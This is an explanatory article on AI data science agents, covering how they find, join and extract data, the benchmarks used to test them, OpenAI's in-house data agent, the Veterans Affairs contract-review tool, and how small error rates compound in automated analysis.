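# AI agents in data science: working across unstructured data and many tools, the errors of automated analysis, and human oversight

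## What a data science agent is

A data science agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a multi-step data analysis with little human direction. A user types a question, such as why refunds rose in March. The agent looks for the relevant data, writes and runs code, reads documents if the answer depends on them, and returns a written finding, often with charts. Software companies sell such agents to businesses, and some social scientists use general-purpose coding agents for the same work.

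Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *Data Agents* that people use the term "data agent" both for simple chatbots that answer database questions and for imagined "data scientists" that need no human at all. Buyers then expect the wrong things, and it becomes hard to assign responsibility for a failure. They define a data agent broadly, as a system that uses a language model and an environment, such as a database or a code interpreter, to produce an output from a task and some raw data.

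### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text as input and generates text in response. It cannot open a file or query a database by itself. For that it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and limits. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, to do something such as run a particular Python script. The harness executes the request and returns the result to the model as text.

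*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's question, its standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model returns a message. A common shorthand for this pattern is plan, act, observe, revise.

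In this loop, the model gets information about the data only through its tool calls, which may return just a handful of rows from a large table. The prompt grows with every step, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so during a long analysis the harness has to replace the earlier history with something shorter. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the analysis is right.

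### One question, from start to report

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Data Agent Benchmark, a test built to resemble the disorder of company data. One of its questions is which English-language books in the category "Literature & Fiction" have an average rating of exactly 5.0. Information about the books is in one database and readers' reviews are in another. The databases use different names for the column that identifies a book and write the identifiers differently, so that bid_123 in one corresponds to bref_123 in the other. No column gives the language, which appears only somewhere in the prose of a free-text field called "details".

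An agent might start with tool calls that list the tables and fetch a few rows from each. With those rows in the prompt, the model drafts a plan: select the fiction titles, find the language of each, attach the reviews, and average the ratings. It writes a query for the category and a short script that searches the "details" text for the language. Then it tries to match books to reviews and gets an empty result. The model fetches a sample of identifiers from both sides, writes code that strips the two prefixes, and runs the match again, this time getting rows back. The script averages the ratings for each book and keeps those at 5.0, and the final message lists the titles. A careful report would also give the number of reviews behind each average, since one five-star review is enough for a perfect score.

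Across the whole benchmark, the three agents that Ma and colleagues tested averaged between 13 and 30 tool calls per question, and one needed 159 on its hardest question. The number of calls is a poor measure of thoroughness because agents can divide the same work differently. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the tables, queried them and added up the results in a single run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used many small commands.

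### The stages of the work and the kinds of data

Data science work starts with finding the data, which in a large organisation can mean choosing among thousands of tables. The next step is cleaning, such as removing duplicate rows or putting dates into one format. Joining means matching records about the same thing from different tables, as with the books and their reviews. Extraction turns unstructured material into values in a table, as with the language of each book. Modelling means fitting a statistical or predictive model, although many business questions, including the one about books, need only an average. Interpretation means working out how the result answers the question, and reporting comes last.

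*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work differently, sorting 45 systems into six stages that run from understanding the business problem to deploying a predictive model and monitoring its performance. Analysts don't always follow such stages in order, and often return to cleaning the data after an odd result in the modelling. The order still matters for errors, because a mistake made early passes into every later stage and can grow on the way. Luo and colleagues count this among the main differences between data agents and general-purpose ones. If the code drops a tenth of the reviews during the join, for example, every later average is based only on the remaining reviews.

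The data comes in three broad kinds. Structured data has fixed fields, like a table of reviews with one column for the rating and another for the date. Semi-structured data has labels but no fixed layout. In a file of web orders in JSON, a text format for labelled records, one order may include a discount code while the next has no such field. Unstructured data has no fixed fields, and includes free text, PDFs, images, video and audio, such as a recorded customer phone call. A single database can hold both structured and unstructured data, since a column in an otherwise tidy table may contain paragraphs of prose. Engineers at six companies building data agents told Ma and colleagues about answers buried in such columns, and 84% of the benchmark's 104 questions require the agent to extract values from text.

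### What an agent is not

When a chatbot suggests code, the user has to run it and report any errors back. A coding agent does this itself. *The train has left the station*, a Brookings commentary by social scientists who had adopted these tools, distinguishes agents by their ability to create scripts and datasets, run the scripts, identify errors and try again. In one example, an agent took less than an hour to produce a twenty-page summary of how businesses responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with charts, statistical analyses and the files needed to replicate it. The example is evidence of the agent's speed, but the commentary reports no check of the summary's accuracy.

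A text-to-SQL translator does a narrower job than a data science agent. It turns a question in plain English into one query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. *QueryGPT* (Johnson, Busch and Khune, 2024) describes such a tool at the ride-hailing company Uber. When asked how many trips Teslas completed in Seattle yesterday, the tool identifies the relevant part of the business, selects tables, discards the columns it does not need, and returns a query with an explanation. The employee still has to decide whether the resulting number answers the question.

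Automated machine learning, or AutoML, starts much later in the process. It takes a finished table in which someone has already marked the column to predict, then searches many algorithms and settings for the combination that predicts best on data held back for testing. It does not find the table or check whether the column is the right one to predict. An agent can use AutoML as one of its tools, alongside SQL.

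The definition is harder to apply to a scheduled report that a model rewrites every week. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if code written in advance fixes its path, even if a language model does some of the steps, and an agent if the model directs its own process and use of tools. By this test, a program that runs the same five queries every Monday and passes the results to a model to write up is a workflow. QueryGPT is mostly a workflow too, because its steps come in a fixed order, although its builders call several of them "agents".

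Suppose instead that the Monday job is a written instruction. Snowflake's *データにグラウンディングされたAIエージェントとアプリで構築を迅速化し、よりスマートに作業する*, a product announcement in Japanese from the cloud database company, describes a feature that works this way. An engineer tells the agent in ordinary language to rebuild Monday's report and sets how often it should do so. Each run stays within the engineer's access permissions and a preset spending quota, and leaves a transcript. If the model works out afresh each week which tables to query and how, this is a data science agent, even though it runs on a schedule. A colleague can review five fixed queries once and trust them until the data change, but an agent could compute revenue differently from one week to the next under the same heading, and only someone who compares the transcripts would notice.

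### How much the person hands over

Agents also differ in how much judgement people delegate to them. In the most limited arrangement, the person chooses the method, including the sample, the variables and the statistical model, and the agent writes the code. The code may still contain mistakes, but the person can check it because they know what it is supposed to do.

In a looser arrangement, the agent proposes and the person approves. The Brookings writers worked this way with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which responded to instructions with a detailed plan that they could accept or change. QueryGPT does this on a smaller scale by showing the list of tables it has selected for the user to confirm or edit. Johnson and colleagues added this step after users complained that the tool had picked the wrong tables. But the person can approve only what the plan specifies. The line "match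 reviews to books", for example, doesn't specify what the code will do with reviews that fail to match.

The most autonomous agents do the whole analysis, and the person reads the report. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes how such an agent writes its own queries, chooses which sources to join and retrieves more data than it returns, without anyone inspecting each action.

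Luo and colleagues place these differences on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the one used for self-driving cars. A level 1 system only answers prompts, and a level 2 system carries out procedures within a process that people designed. At level 3, the agent also designs the process, while people review its plans and results. A level 4 agent would work without supervision and look for problems on its own, and a level 5 agent would invent new methods. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which first proposed the scale, describes people moving from doing the work to supervising it and finally to having no part in it. In early 2026, Luo and colleagues considered level 3 the research frontier and thought existing systems had only partly reached it because they depended on curated tools and data.

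Some products have since begun to take the initiative. *Databricks' new Genie tool is the latest sign of the AI industry's...* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in November the data company Databricks launched a version of its Genie assistant that runs continuously in the background, follows an office worker's activity through the day and makes suggestions unprompted. Level 4 also requires enough reliability to work without supervision, which a product launch cannot establish. Another weakness of the scale is that it grades systems, although delegation depends as much on the user. For example, the same coding agent can ask for permission at every step or never ask, depending on a setting its user controls.

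### How many people use them

Figures on the use of agents are incomplete, and several of the most quotable ones measure something else. The best survey of researchers is Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists who responded in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research at least once and 20% used a coding agent more than once a week, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Agent use varied widely by field, from 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists to 6% in public health and 4% in education. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than double the rate among tenured professors.

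The true share at that time was probably lower. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited the respondents for a study that offered free access to its models, which probably attracted people who were already curious. However, the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents only through a desktop application. The fieldwork is also nine months old, which is a long time in this market.

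Uber reports 1.2 million interactive queries a month on its entire data platform, most of which people presumably wrote themselves. Ma and colleagues mistakenly write that Uber's QueryGPT alone handles over 1.2 million a month. QueryGPT had about 300 daily users in September 2024, during a limited release, and 78% of them said it saved them time. Ma and colleagues also mention an internal data agent at OpenAI that thousands of employees use.

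More recent figures come from vendors. Snowflake (2026) reported that more than 8,500 customer accounts were using CoWork, its agent for business users, every week at the end of October 2026, up by more than 2,700 from the previous quarter. The count does not show how many people use the agent in each account. According to MarketBeat's *What Snowflake (SNOW) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, 32% of the company's users were using CoCo, its agent for data teams. However, Snowflake's Japanese announcement cites a 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte, in which 38% of organisations were piloting AI agents of some kind and only 11% had them in production. Oreskovic likewise describes AI as still experimental in most business functions other than programming.

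Public bodies have so far mostly measured AI use in general. The OECD estimates that 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52% of those with 250 or more, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Such totals can hide large differences between tasks. In a late 2025 survey of 175 Australian government agencies, summarised in IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*, 87% used AI for something, but only 15% used it to manage their own information.

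## How an agent finds and combines data across tools

To answer the question about five-star books, an agent can list every table it can access and look at a few rows of each. This stops working in a large company, which may have tens of thousands of tables, several of which appear to hold the answer. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) quotes a colleague who spends "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, because some include people who use the product without logging in and others don't. A query that counts daily users runs without error on both kinds of table but returns different numbers. Current models can usually write the query, so the harder part is often finding the right table and knowing what its rows mean.

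### The information an agent needs about a table

A schema lists the tables in a database, with the name and type of each column. It can show that two tables both have a column called user_id, but not which users each table covers. Metadata is information about data, including the schema, a table's owner and the time of its last update. Lineage is metadata that records where a table came from and which tables and reports depend on it. If a sales table counts refunds twice, the lineage shows which dashboards are also wrong.

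A data catalogue is a searchable index of this metadata, often with a glossary of company terms. According to *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), catalogues are rarely complete, because people leave new tables undocumented or put definitions in documents that never reach the catalogue.

A semantic layer defines a company's business terms and connects each one to particular columns and calculations. Snowflake's *Die Agenten-Kontextschicht für vertrauenswürdige Data Agents* (2026) points out that "customer" can mean different things in different systems, so a company's finance and sales records may disagree even though people trust both. A semantic layer lets an agent look up which meaning applies instead of having to infer it from column names and whatever documents it finds.

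Retrieval means searching a large collection for the few items relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt. Agents need it because the descriptions of tens of thousands of tables will not fit in a context window. The simplest search looks for words that the question and a text share. Another method converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "people who stopped paying" can find a table this way even if its description mentions only cancelled subscriptions.

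### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of how its in-house data agent finds and combines data. In January 2026 the company's data platform held more than 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and had over 3,500 internal users. Two engineers built the agent in three months, according to VentureBeat, using GPT-5.2 without training the model further. Employees ask it questions in Slack or on a web page.

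The agent draws on six layers of context. The first is schemas, lineage and past queries, which show which tables people usually join. The second is descriptions written by people who know the tables, including problems a newcomer would not guess. For the third, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads the code that produces each table and records what one row stands for, how often the data change and which similar tables exist. Xu and colleagues think this layer matters a great deal, because the code shows what its programmers filtered out, while the schema and query history do not.

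The fourth layer is the company's own writing in Slack, Google Docs and Notion. When an employee asked why the use of connectors had dipped in December, the agent answered that a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November. From the usage figures alone, it would have seemed that people had lost interest. The fifth layer is memory, which stores corrections from earlier conversations. The sixth is live inspection of the database, which the agent uses when the stored information is missing or out of date.

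ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, the head of the data platform, explains how the system combines the layers. Once a day, a program merges the first three into a single description of each table and computes an embedding of that description. When a question arrives, the system embeds it and retrieves the tables with the closest descriptions, also using exact text matching. It then adds relevant documents and memories before the model starts its loop of tool calls.

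Memory stores details that the other layers don't reveal. In one case, selecting the users in an experiment required matching an exact string in the experiment's settings, which the agent had no way of knowing. Once someone had corrected it, it could save the string for next time. Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two screenshots of the same question, about daily logged-in users of ChatGPT's image generator. Without memory, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds, but with memory it finished in 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a single example chosen by the company, and one run was incomplete, so it doesn't show the average speed-up or whether memory improves accuracy. Memory can also spread mistakes, because users can save a correction for the whole company, and a wrong one would affect other people's answers.

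Several of the team's first ideas made the agent worse. It had about 40 tools, many of which did similar jobs, and the model often picked the wrong one, so the team removed the overlaps and cut the number to about 13. They also tried retrieving from all past queries, but most of those were one-off explorations, so they began to rank queries by how much people relied on them, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. The answers also got worse when the team gave the agent detailed step-by-step instructions, and improved when they described the goal in general terms.

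Tang told VentureBeat that the model tended to settle on a plausible table and start the analysis at once, which she called "a really big problem". The team now instructs it to compare candidate tables for longer before calculating anything, and reports better results. The team also found that a small amount of accurate context worked better than a large amount of unfiltered context.

To check whether a change has made the agent better or worse, the team uses a set of questions with hand-written SQL queries. They run the agent's query and the hand-written one, and a grading model compares the code and the results, allowing for harmless differences such as an extra column. The agent inherits the permissions of the person asking, so it can query only the tables that person can already see.

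All of this comes from OpenAI, which built the agent and sells the models it uses, and its account includes no figure for how often the agent is right. The lessons about tools and context are more believable because they include failures and the team could draw on its own tests. But they may not apply to companies with less organized data. Code in a single repository produces every table on OpenAI's platform, and each table has a named owner and a note on how fresh its data should be. Tang advises companies with scattered data to organize it before building an agent.

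The system has changed since January. By May it covered 90,000 datasets and 1.5 exabytes, and ran on GPT-5.5. In March OpenAI had no plans to sell it, but in September the company launched a version for customers. The launch announcement, *Now everyone can put data to work* (OpenAI, 2026), describes an agent that takes definitions from the customer's existing semantic layers and dashboards. *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the agent combines this context afresh for each analysis rather than building a lasting store of its own, and that OpenAI has published no accuracy figure for it.

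OpenAI may now be adding such a store. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *OpenAI 傳開發 Athena 數據平台 助 AI 代理擺脫瞎猜提升精準度* (2026), citing The Information, says that OpenAI is developing a semantic layer called Athena after customers complained about accuracy. Athena would hold a company's definitions of terms such as revenue, so that agents need not work them out for every task. The product is at an early stage. OpenAI also has a commercial motive, since companies find it harder to replace a semantic layer than a model.

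PYMNTS's *DoorDash Gives 10,000 Employees an AI Data Analyst* reports that the pass rate of the delivery company's agent, Vera, rose from 43% to 90% on the company's own test of 1,900 questions, and that DoorDash gives more credit to organising its data than to using a better model.

### How much context adds

Other things changed along with the context in company accounts like these, so readers can't tell how much difference the context made. SynthCorp, which Google researchers presented in November 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because it gives the same model different amounts of information about the same data.

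SynthCorp generates an artificial company by simulating its history. In one small example, a coffee shop trades for 14 days. On day 3 it starts recording the customer's choice of milk. This leaves a frozen copy of the old sales table, a new table where the milk column is blank for earlier sales, and a memo announcing the change. On day 10 it makes staff drinks free, so rows with a price of $0 appear. An analyst who wants the average price of an oat-milk drink has to choose the right table and leave out the free drinks, and the reason for doing so is in a memo.

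The program logs all these events and hides the log from the agents being tested. A panel of language models uses the log to write and check a reference program for each question. The output of this reference program is the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues generated 256 tasks and seven sets of company data this way. The largest set has about 1,400 tables. Four-fifths of the tasks require evidence from documents or the catalogue as well as a query. On the largest company, an ordinary word search returned all the tables a task needed in its first 50 results only 55% of the time.

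The study tested three models in four settings. Gemma 4 is a small model and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much larger, both with downloadable weights, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a leading commercial model. In the first two settings, the model wrote a single query and could retry once if it caused an error. In the other two, it worked as an agent, either with tools for searching tables, documents and the glossary, or with a command line and the same material as files.

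| What the model had | Gemma 4 26B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 33.3% | 41.9% | 54.6% |
| Schema and one retrieved document | 42.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Agent with search tools | 54.6% | 76.6% | 86.6% |
| Agent with files and a command line | 47.1% | 77.7% | 88.8% |

Adding one document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points, and multi-step search added another 12 to 20. Gemma with search tools did as well as Opus with only a schema. The search agents could also look at their results and try again, so some of the gain from search probably comes from correcting mistakes rather than finding more documents.

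More context did not always help. For the simulated logistics company, all three models scored lower with the document than without it, and Gemma fell from 67% to 47%. This may be chance, since there were only 19 tasks, but it fits OpenAI's experience that irrelevant context does harm. Opus also read more text when it used the files and command line, about 226,000 tokens (the fragments models divide text into) per correct answer, compared with 102,000 using the search tools, largely because shell commands often return whole documents.

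The score of 88.8% understates what Opus could do. In 56% of its failed runs in that setting, the numbers were right but the format differed from the reference, for example with names in place of identifiers. If these runs count as correct, Opus matches the reference programs on 94% of runs. The tasks are also easier than they look once the agent has found the right document, because in 91% of cases the document or glossary names the exact table, column or code it needs, and 93% of the documents include fragments of SQL. Real policy memos probably contain less of this detail.

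One of the remaining failures was on a composite task, which combines several complications in one question. The task asked for a summary as of 21 August 2026, including the number of Bronze members in a loyalty scheme. On 26 August the company had reassigned members to new tiers and overwritten the old ones, but a separate history table kept the earlier tiers with their dates. The correct count from that table was 826. Opus counted the current tiers in all 12 runs and got 880, although it filled in the other seven columns correctly. It never queried the history table, even though the table appeared in its tool output in two runs. Because 880 looks plausible, an agent can avoid this error only by checking whether the table has changed since the date in the question.

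Opus generally handles composite tasks well. With search tools it scored 91% on the 11 tasks from the largest company that combine several rules, against 76% for DeepSeek and 33% for Gemma. But the loyalty example weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that high agreement between agents and reference programs confirms that the references are right. The first draft of this example's reference program made the same mistake as Opus, and the panel corrected it only by consulting the hidden log. Models can evidently agree on a wrong answer, and a user who repeated the question 12 times would have been falsely reassured by the consistent results.

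### The five-stage loop

*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) divides an agent's work into perception, planning, execution, verification and repair. This division puts more weight than the simpler cycle of plan, act, observe and revise on understanding the data before planning and on checking results even when no error appears. An agent can move back and forth between the stages, for example returning to perception after a failed query.

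In the perception stage, the agent inspects the data's structure, samples some values, links records about the same thing across sources, and estimates how reliable those links are. For the loyalty question, this would include finding both tier tables and noting that only one keeps past tiers.

The agent uses what it has learned about the data to plan its steps. Some systems explore a tree of possible plans and use the results of each branch to decide where to search next. Others generate several plans and keep the most promising, or choose from a few ready-made strategies, such as a short method for simple questions and a longer one for hard ones. The agent then runs the code. Because each result can affect what to do next, it can't decide the full sequence of tool calls in advance.

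Verification covers intermediate results as well as the final one. For example, an agent can compare the number of rows before and after a join, or check a total against a published report. Zhou and colleagues stress that an analysis can finish with a plausible answer and no error message even if an early assumption was false. When an error message appears, it may come from a step well after the one that caused the problem.

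To repair an error, the agent has to trace it to its source and redo the work from there. A code fix usually depends on the layout of one table, so it's hard to reuse elsewhere unless the agent can state the general lesson. OpenAI's memory partly does this by storing corrections for later questions.

Zhou and colleagues list agents' failure to ask for clarification as an open problem. OpenAI's agent does ask when a question is unclear, but if the user doesn't reply, it uses a default. For instance, if a question about business growth gives no dates, the agent may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions alongside the answer, so a user who reads them can correct the period.

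### How errors compound

Checking matters because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long analysis. Suppose an analysis has *n* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and errors at different steps are independent. The probability that every step is right is then *p*ⁿ. With 30 steps at 98% each, this is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To get all 30 steps right 90% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time.

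The calculation doesn't account for mistakes that agents notice and repair. If an agent repaired half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step would fall from 2% to 1%, and the chance of a fully correct analysis would rise to about 74%. If it repaired four-fifths, the chance would be about 89%.

Even this version treats the steps as independent, but repair makes them depend on each other. When a join returns no rows at step 12, the agent goes back to the identifiers it read at step 3 and may find other problems there. Whether an early mistake survives therefore depends on what happens later. The chance of repair also varies with the kind of mistake. OpenAI's agent investigates when a query returns zero rows, but it has no reason to recheck a plausible count of 880 members. An agent could repair nearly every visible mistake and almost none of the plausible ones, so an average repair rate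 would be a poor guide to the errors left in the final report.

Dependence between steps can also work the other way, when one bad choice makes every later step wrong. Suppose an agent picks the wrong table in 2% of analyses, which makes every step in those analyses wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step is still right 98% of the time, but 98% of the analyses are entirely correct, compared with 55% if errors at each step were independent. Working out the accuracy of whole analyses therefore requires knowing both the accuracy of single steps and whether mistakes cluster in a few analyses or are spread across many.

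### How long sessions go wrong

When a user asks a series of questions that build on one another, a mistake in one answer can carry into later ones. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 tasks based on notebooks from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets and analyses. The tasks contain 2,225 user requests, or about 33 per task. Later requests depend on definitions and results from an average of 11 requests earlier.

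One task follows a 36-turn analysis of where Netflix might expand. At turn 18 the user wants to see the effect of a different cut-off for long films, but only for that request. At turn 24 the user asks about the top markets from turn 23 but wants their scores from turn 12, before the scoring included a penalty. The agent has to keep several versions of the analysis separate and know which one applies to each request.

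The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45%. GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.6%, and two Chinese models scored lower. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session. These models date from the first half of 2026 and stronger ones have appeared since, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

Depending on the model, 52% to 69% of the failures came from the length of the session. The most common of these were cascade errors, in which the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. Agents also often applied the wrong version of a definition or failed to restore an old one. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

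One early mistake can cause many later turns to count as wrong, and later turns tend to be harder because they combine more previous results, so the 47-point fall doesn't mean that the agents became that much worse at analysis during a session. The early mistake still harms someone who acts on the last answer in the session.

Agents also took about four fewer steps per turn late in a session than at the start. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on variables they had already created and checked them less. However, more steps did not guarantee better answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 170 steps per task and was less accurate than Gemini, which averaged 118.

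In a final experiment, the researchers wiped the agent's code environment once during each session. This deleted its tables and variables but left the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. The effect varied with how accurate the agent had been on the same later turns without a reset. The reset helped slightly on tasks where that accuracy was below 30% and did substantial harm on tasks where it was above 70%.

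Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset removes corrupted results in bad sessions and useful ones in good sessions. That is plausible, but sorting the sessions into good and bad would produce some of this pattern by itself. Agents' results vary from run to run, so tasks chosen for an unusually poor or unusually good first run will tend to score closer to average on the second. This alone may explain the small gain in the poor sessions.

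## Turning text and other unstructured material into countable data

To answer the question about five-star books, the agent had to find each book's language in a paragraph of text and record it in a separate column. Every later step treated that column as fact, although extraction is a form of measurement and can be wrong. A bilingual edition could get either label, and a book "translated from English" could easily be mislabeled as English.

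A measurement needs a definition of what it measures. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to specify the concept, have a valid rubric for it and give the model enough context before asking for any labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) describes a tension between making such rules repeatable and capturing the concept. For example, everyone who counts the word "unsafe" gets the same number, but the count misses complaints that use other words. A reader's overall judgement gets closer to the concept, but two careful readers may disagree. If a manager asks how many customers complained about safety last month without defining a safety complaint, the agent has to choose a definition.

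### Four ways to extract a value

The cheapest method is a regular expression, a written pattern that a program looks for in text, such as a dollar sign followed by digits and commas. It costs almost nothing to run on a million rows and gives the same result every time, and a colleague can read the rule. It fails when people write things in ways its author did not expect. In one dataset from a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, contract amounts appear as 1500000, $1,500,000, 1.5M, "one million five hundred thousand dollars" and even $1,050,000 + $450,000. The dollar-sign pattern finds $1,500,000 but leaves three of the other entries blank, which someone may notice. It takes only the first amount from the sum, so the column holds a plausible number that is $450,000 too low. The agents tested on that benchmark still relied almost entirely on regular expressions to extract values from text.

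PDFs need a document parser first. A PDF usually stores characters and their positions on the page, so a table may be only aligned text. The parser works out the rows and columns from the positions. If the page is a scan, the parser also has to recognise the characters in an image, which takes more computing. Parsers commonly read straight across two columns of text or lose the headings of a table that continues on the next page. If the parser misses an empty cell, the values to its right may all shift one column left, putting the 2024 figure under 2023. Character recognition confuses 0 with O and 1 with I. Ma and colleagues imitated these errors by corrupting contract numbers separately in two tables, so the same contract number could be misspelled differently in each. Phone calls similarly need speech recognition, and one missed "not" can reverse what the customer said.

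A third method is to have a language model read each row. A program inserts each text into the same prompt, along with the category definitions, and the model returns a label. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains this as text completion with a fixed set of permitted endings, such as "specific" or "vague". The main advantage is flexibility, since adding a category only requires writing a new description. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) notes that researchers can therefore try categories that no existing tool covers, but that a dedicated tool, where a suitable one exists, is efficient and applies its rules consistently.

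The cost of this method rises with the number and length of the texts, and people also have to write and test the prompt. The *Methodological Guide* points out that labelling by hand can be cheaper for a small project. Models can interpret amounts written as "1.5M" or in words, but they make other mistakes. A program may cut off a long document before the relevant page, and the model may then return a value from the part it received instead of leaving the field blank. Labels can also change with the wording of the prompt.

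Some database systems build this method into their query language. An ordinary filter might keep the rows where the price is above $100. A semantic operator takes a condition in plain language, such as "the customer reports a safety fault", and a model judges each row. LOTUS, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley released in 2024, has plain-language versions of filtering, joining, ranking and summarising. Joins can be expensive, because matching 1,000 complaints to 1,000 product descriptions means judging a million pairs. To reduce the cost, LOTUS can score the pairs with a cheap method and send only the uncertain ones to an expensive model. It uses a sample to set the cut-offs so that, with a chosen probability, the result closely matches what the expensive model would have produced alone. The guarantee does not cover the expensive model's own mistakes, such as misreading sarcasm, which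 LOTUS would reproduce.

DocETL, also from Berkeley, was designed for long documents. It can rewrite one instruction as several steps, such as splitting a contract into sections, extracting values from each and merging the results. This avoids truncating the document. Because a definition on page 2 may change the meaning of an amount on page 40, DocETL can also attach surrounding text to each section. Palimpzest, from MIT, chooses among models and methods based on whether the user cares most about cost, speed or quality. Its 2025 successor, Abacus, estimates how well the alternatives perform by trying them on sample inputs. Snowflake added similar operators to its commercial database in 2025 under the name AISQL.

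Ma and colleagues note that tests of these systems usually start with a sequence of operators that someone has already written. Good scores therefore don't show that an agent would choose the right operator or write a sensible condition for it.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A US government program from 2025 shows how these problems can combine. In February 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, had at least 76,000 contracts. According to the newsroom ProPublica, which obtained the code, Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool to find ones the VA could cancel. He was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, and had just joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk. He finished a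 first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. The tool marked contracts as inessential with the label "MUNCHABLE".

It sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then classified the contract as munchable or not based on the same text. According to ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts, OpenAI had models that accepted over 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

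Many of the values were badly wrong. The model put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or roughly $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the program had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes the model had picked an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were in a public database, so extracting them was unnecessary.

The definition of the category also caused errors. The prompt told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not explain how the VA works or which services the law requires. The model flagged office internet connections because they were several steps removed from patients. For another contract, it entered "not found" in every field and still recommended cancellation because it found no evidence of clinical support. That contract paid to maintain the ceiling lifts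 that hospital staff use to move patients. A simple rule that sent contracts with blank fields to a person would have caught this error.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top and said the department cancelled nothing without human review. ProPublica found at least two dozen of the flagged contracts among those cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) announced a large round of cuts on 5 March, before Lavingia started work, and the department did not disclose how it made later decisions.

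Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said VA staff had corrected the wrong values. He added that he would never advise anyone to "run my code and do what it says". VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said contracting experts and senior staff examined contracts several times before any cancellation.

The VA's inspector general later found similar errors in the department's reports to Congress, according to Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). In May 2025 the VA had reported ending 446 contracts worth $120.9 billion. The inspector general counted 435 terminations across a larger set of contracts and valued them at about $1.1 billion. The VA had listed one contract worth about $74 million at more than $21 billion. VA officials attributed the errors to a faulty dashboard and to staff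 who didn't know contracting terms, and Military Times reports no finding about the AI tool. The department maintains that the cancellations did not harm veterans' care.

### How small error rates distort a count

ProPublica's examples show that the tool made serious mistakes, but not how often it made them. The effect of mistakes on a count depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other cases it does not flag.

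Suppose that 5% of customer messages really report a safety fault, and that a model labels them with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of every 1,000 messages, 50 report a fault, and the model flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 950, or 47.5 on average. With *p* for the true share, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the observed share is:

observed share = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%

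The model labels almost 95% of the messages correctly, but it counts nearly twice as many faults as there are, and just over half of the messages it flags are false alarms. False alarms are this common because 95% of the messages report no fault, and the model can wrongly flag any of them.

Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for the true share:

*p* = (observed share + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%

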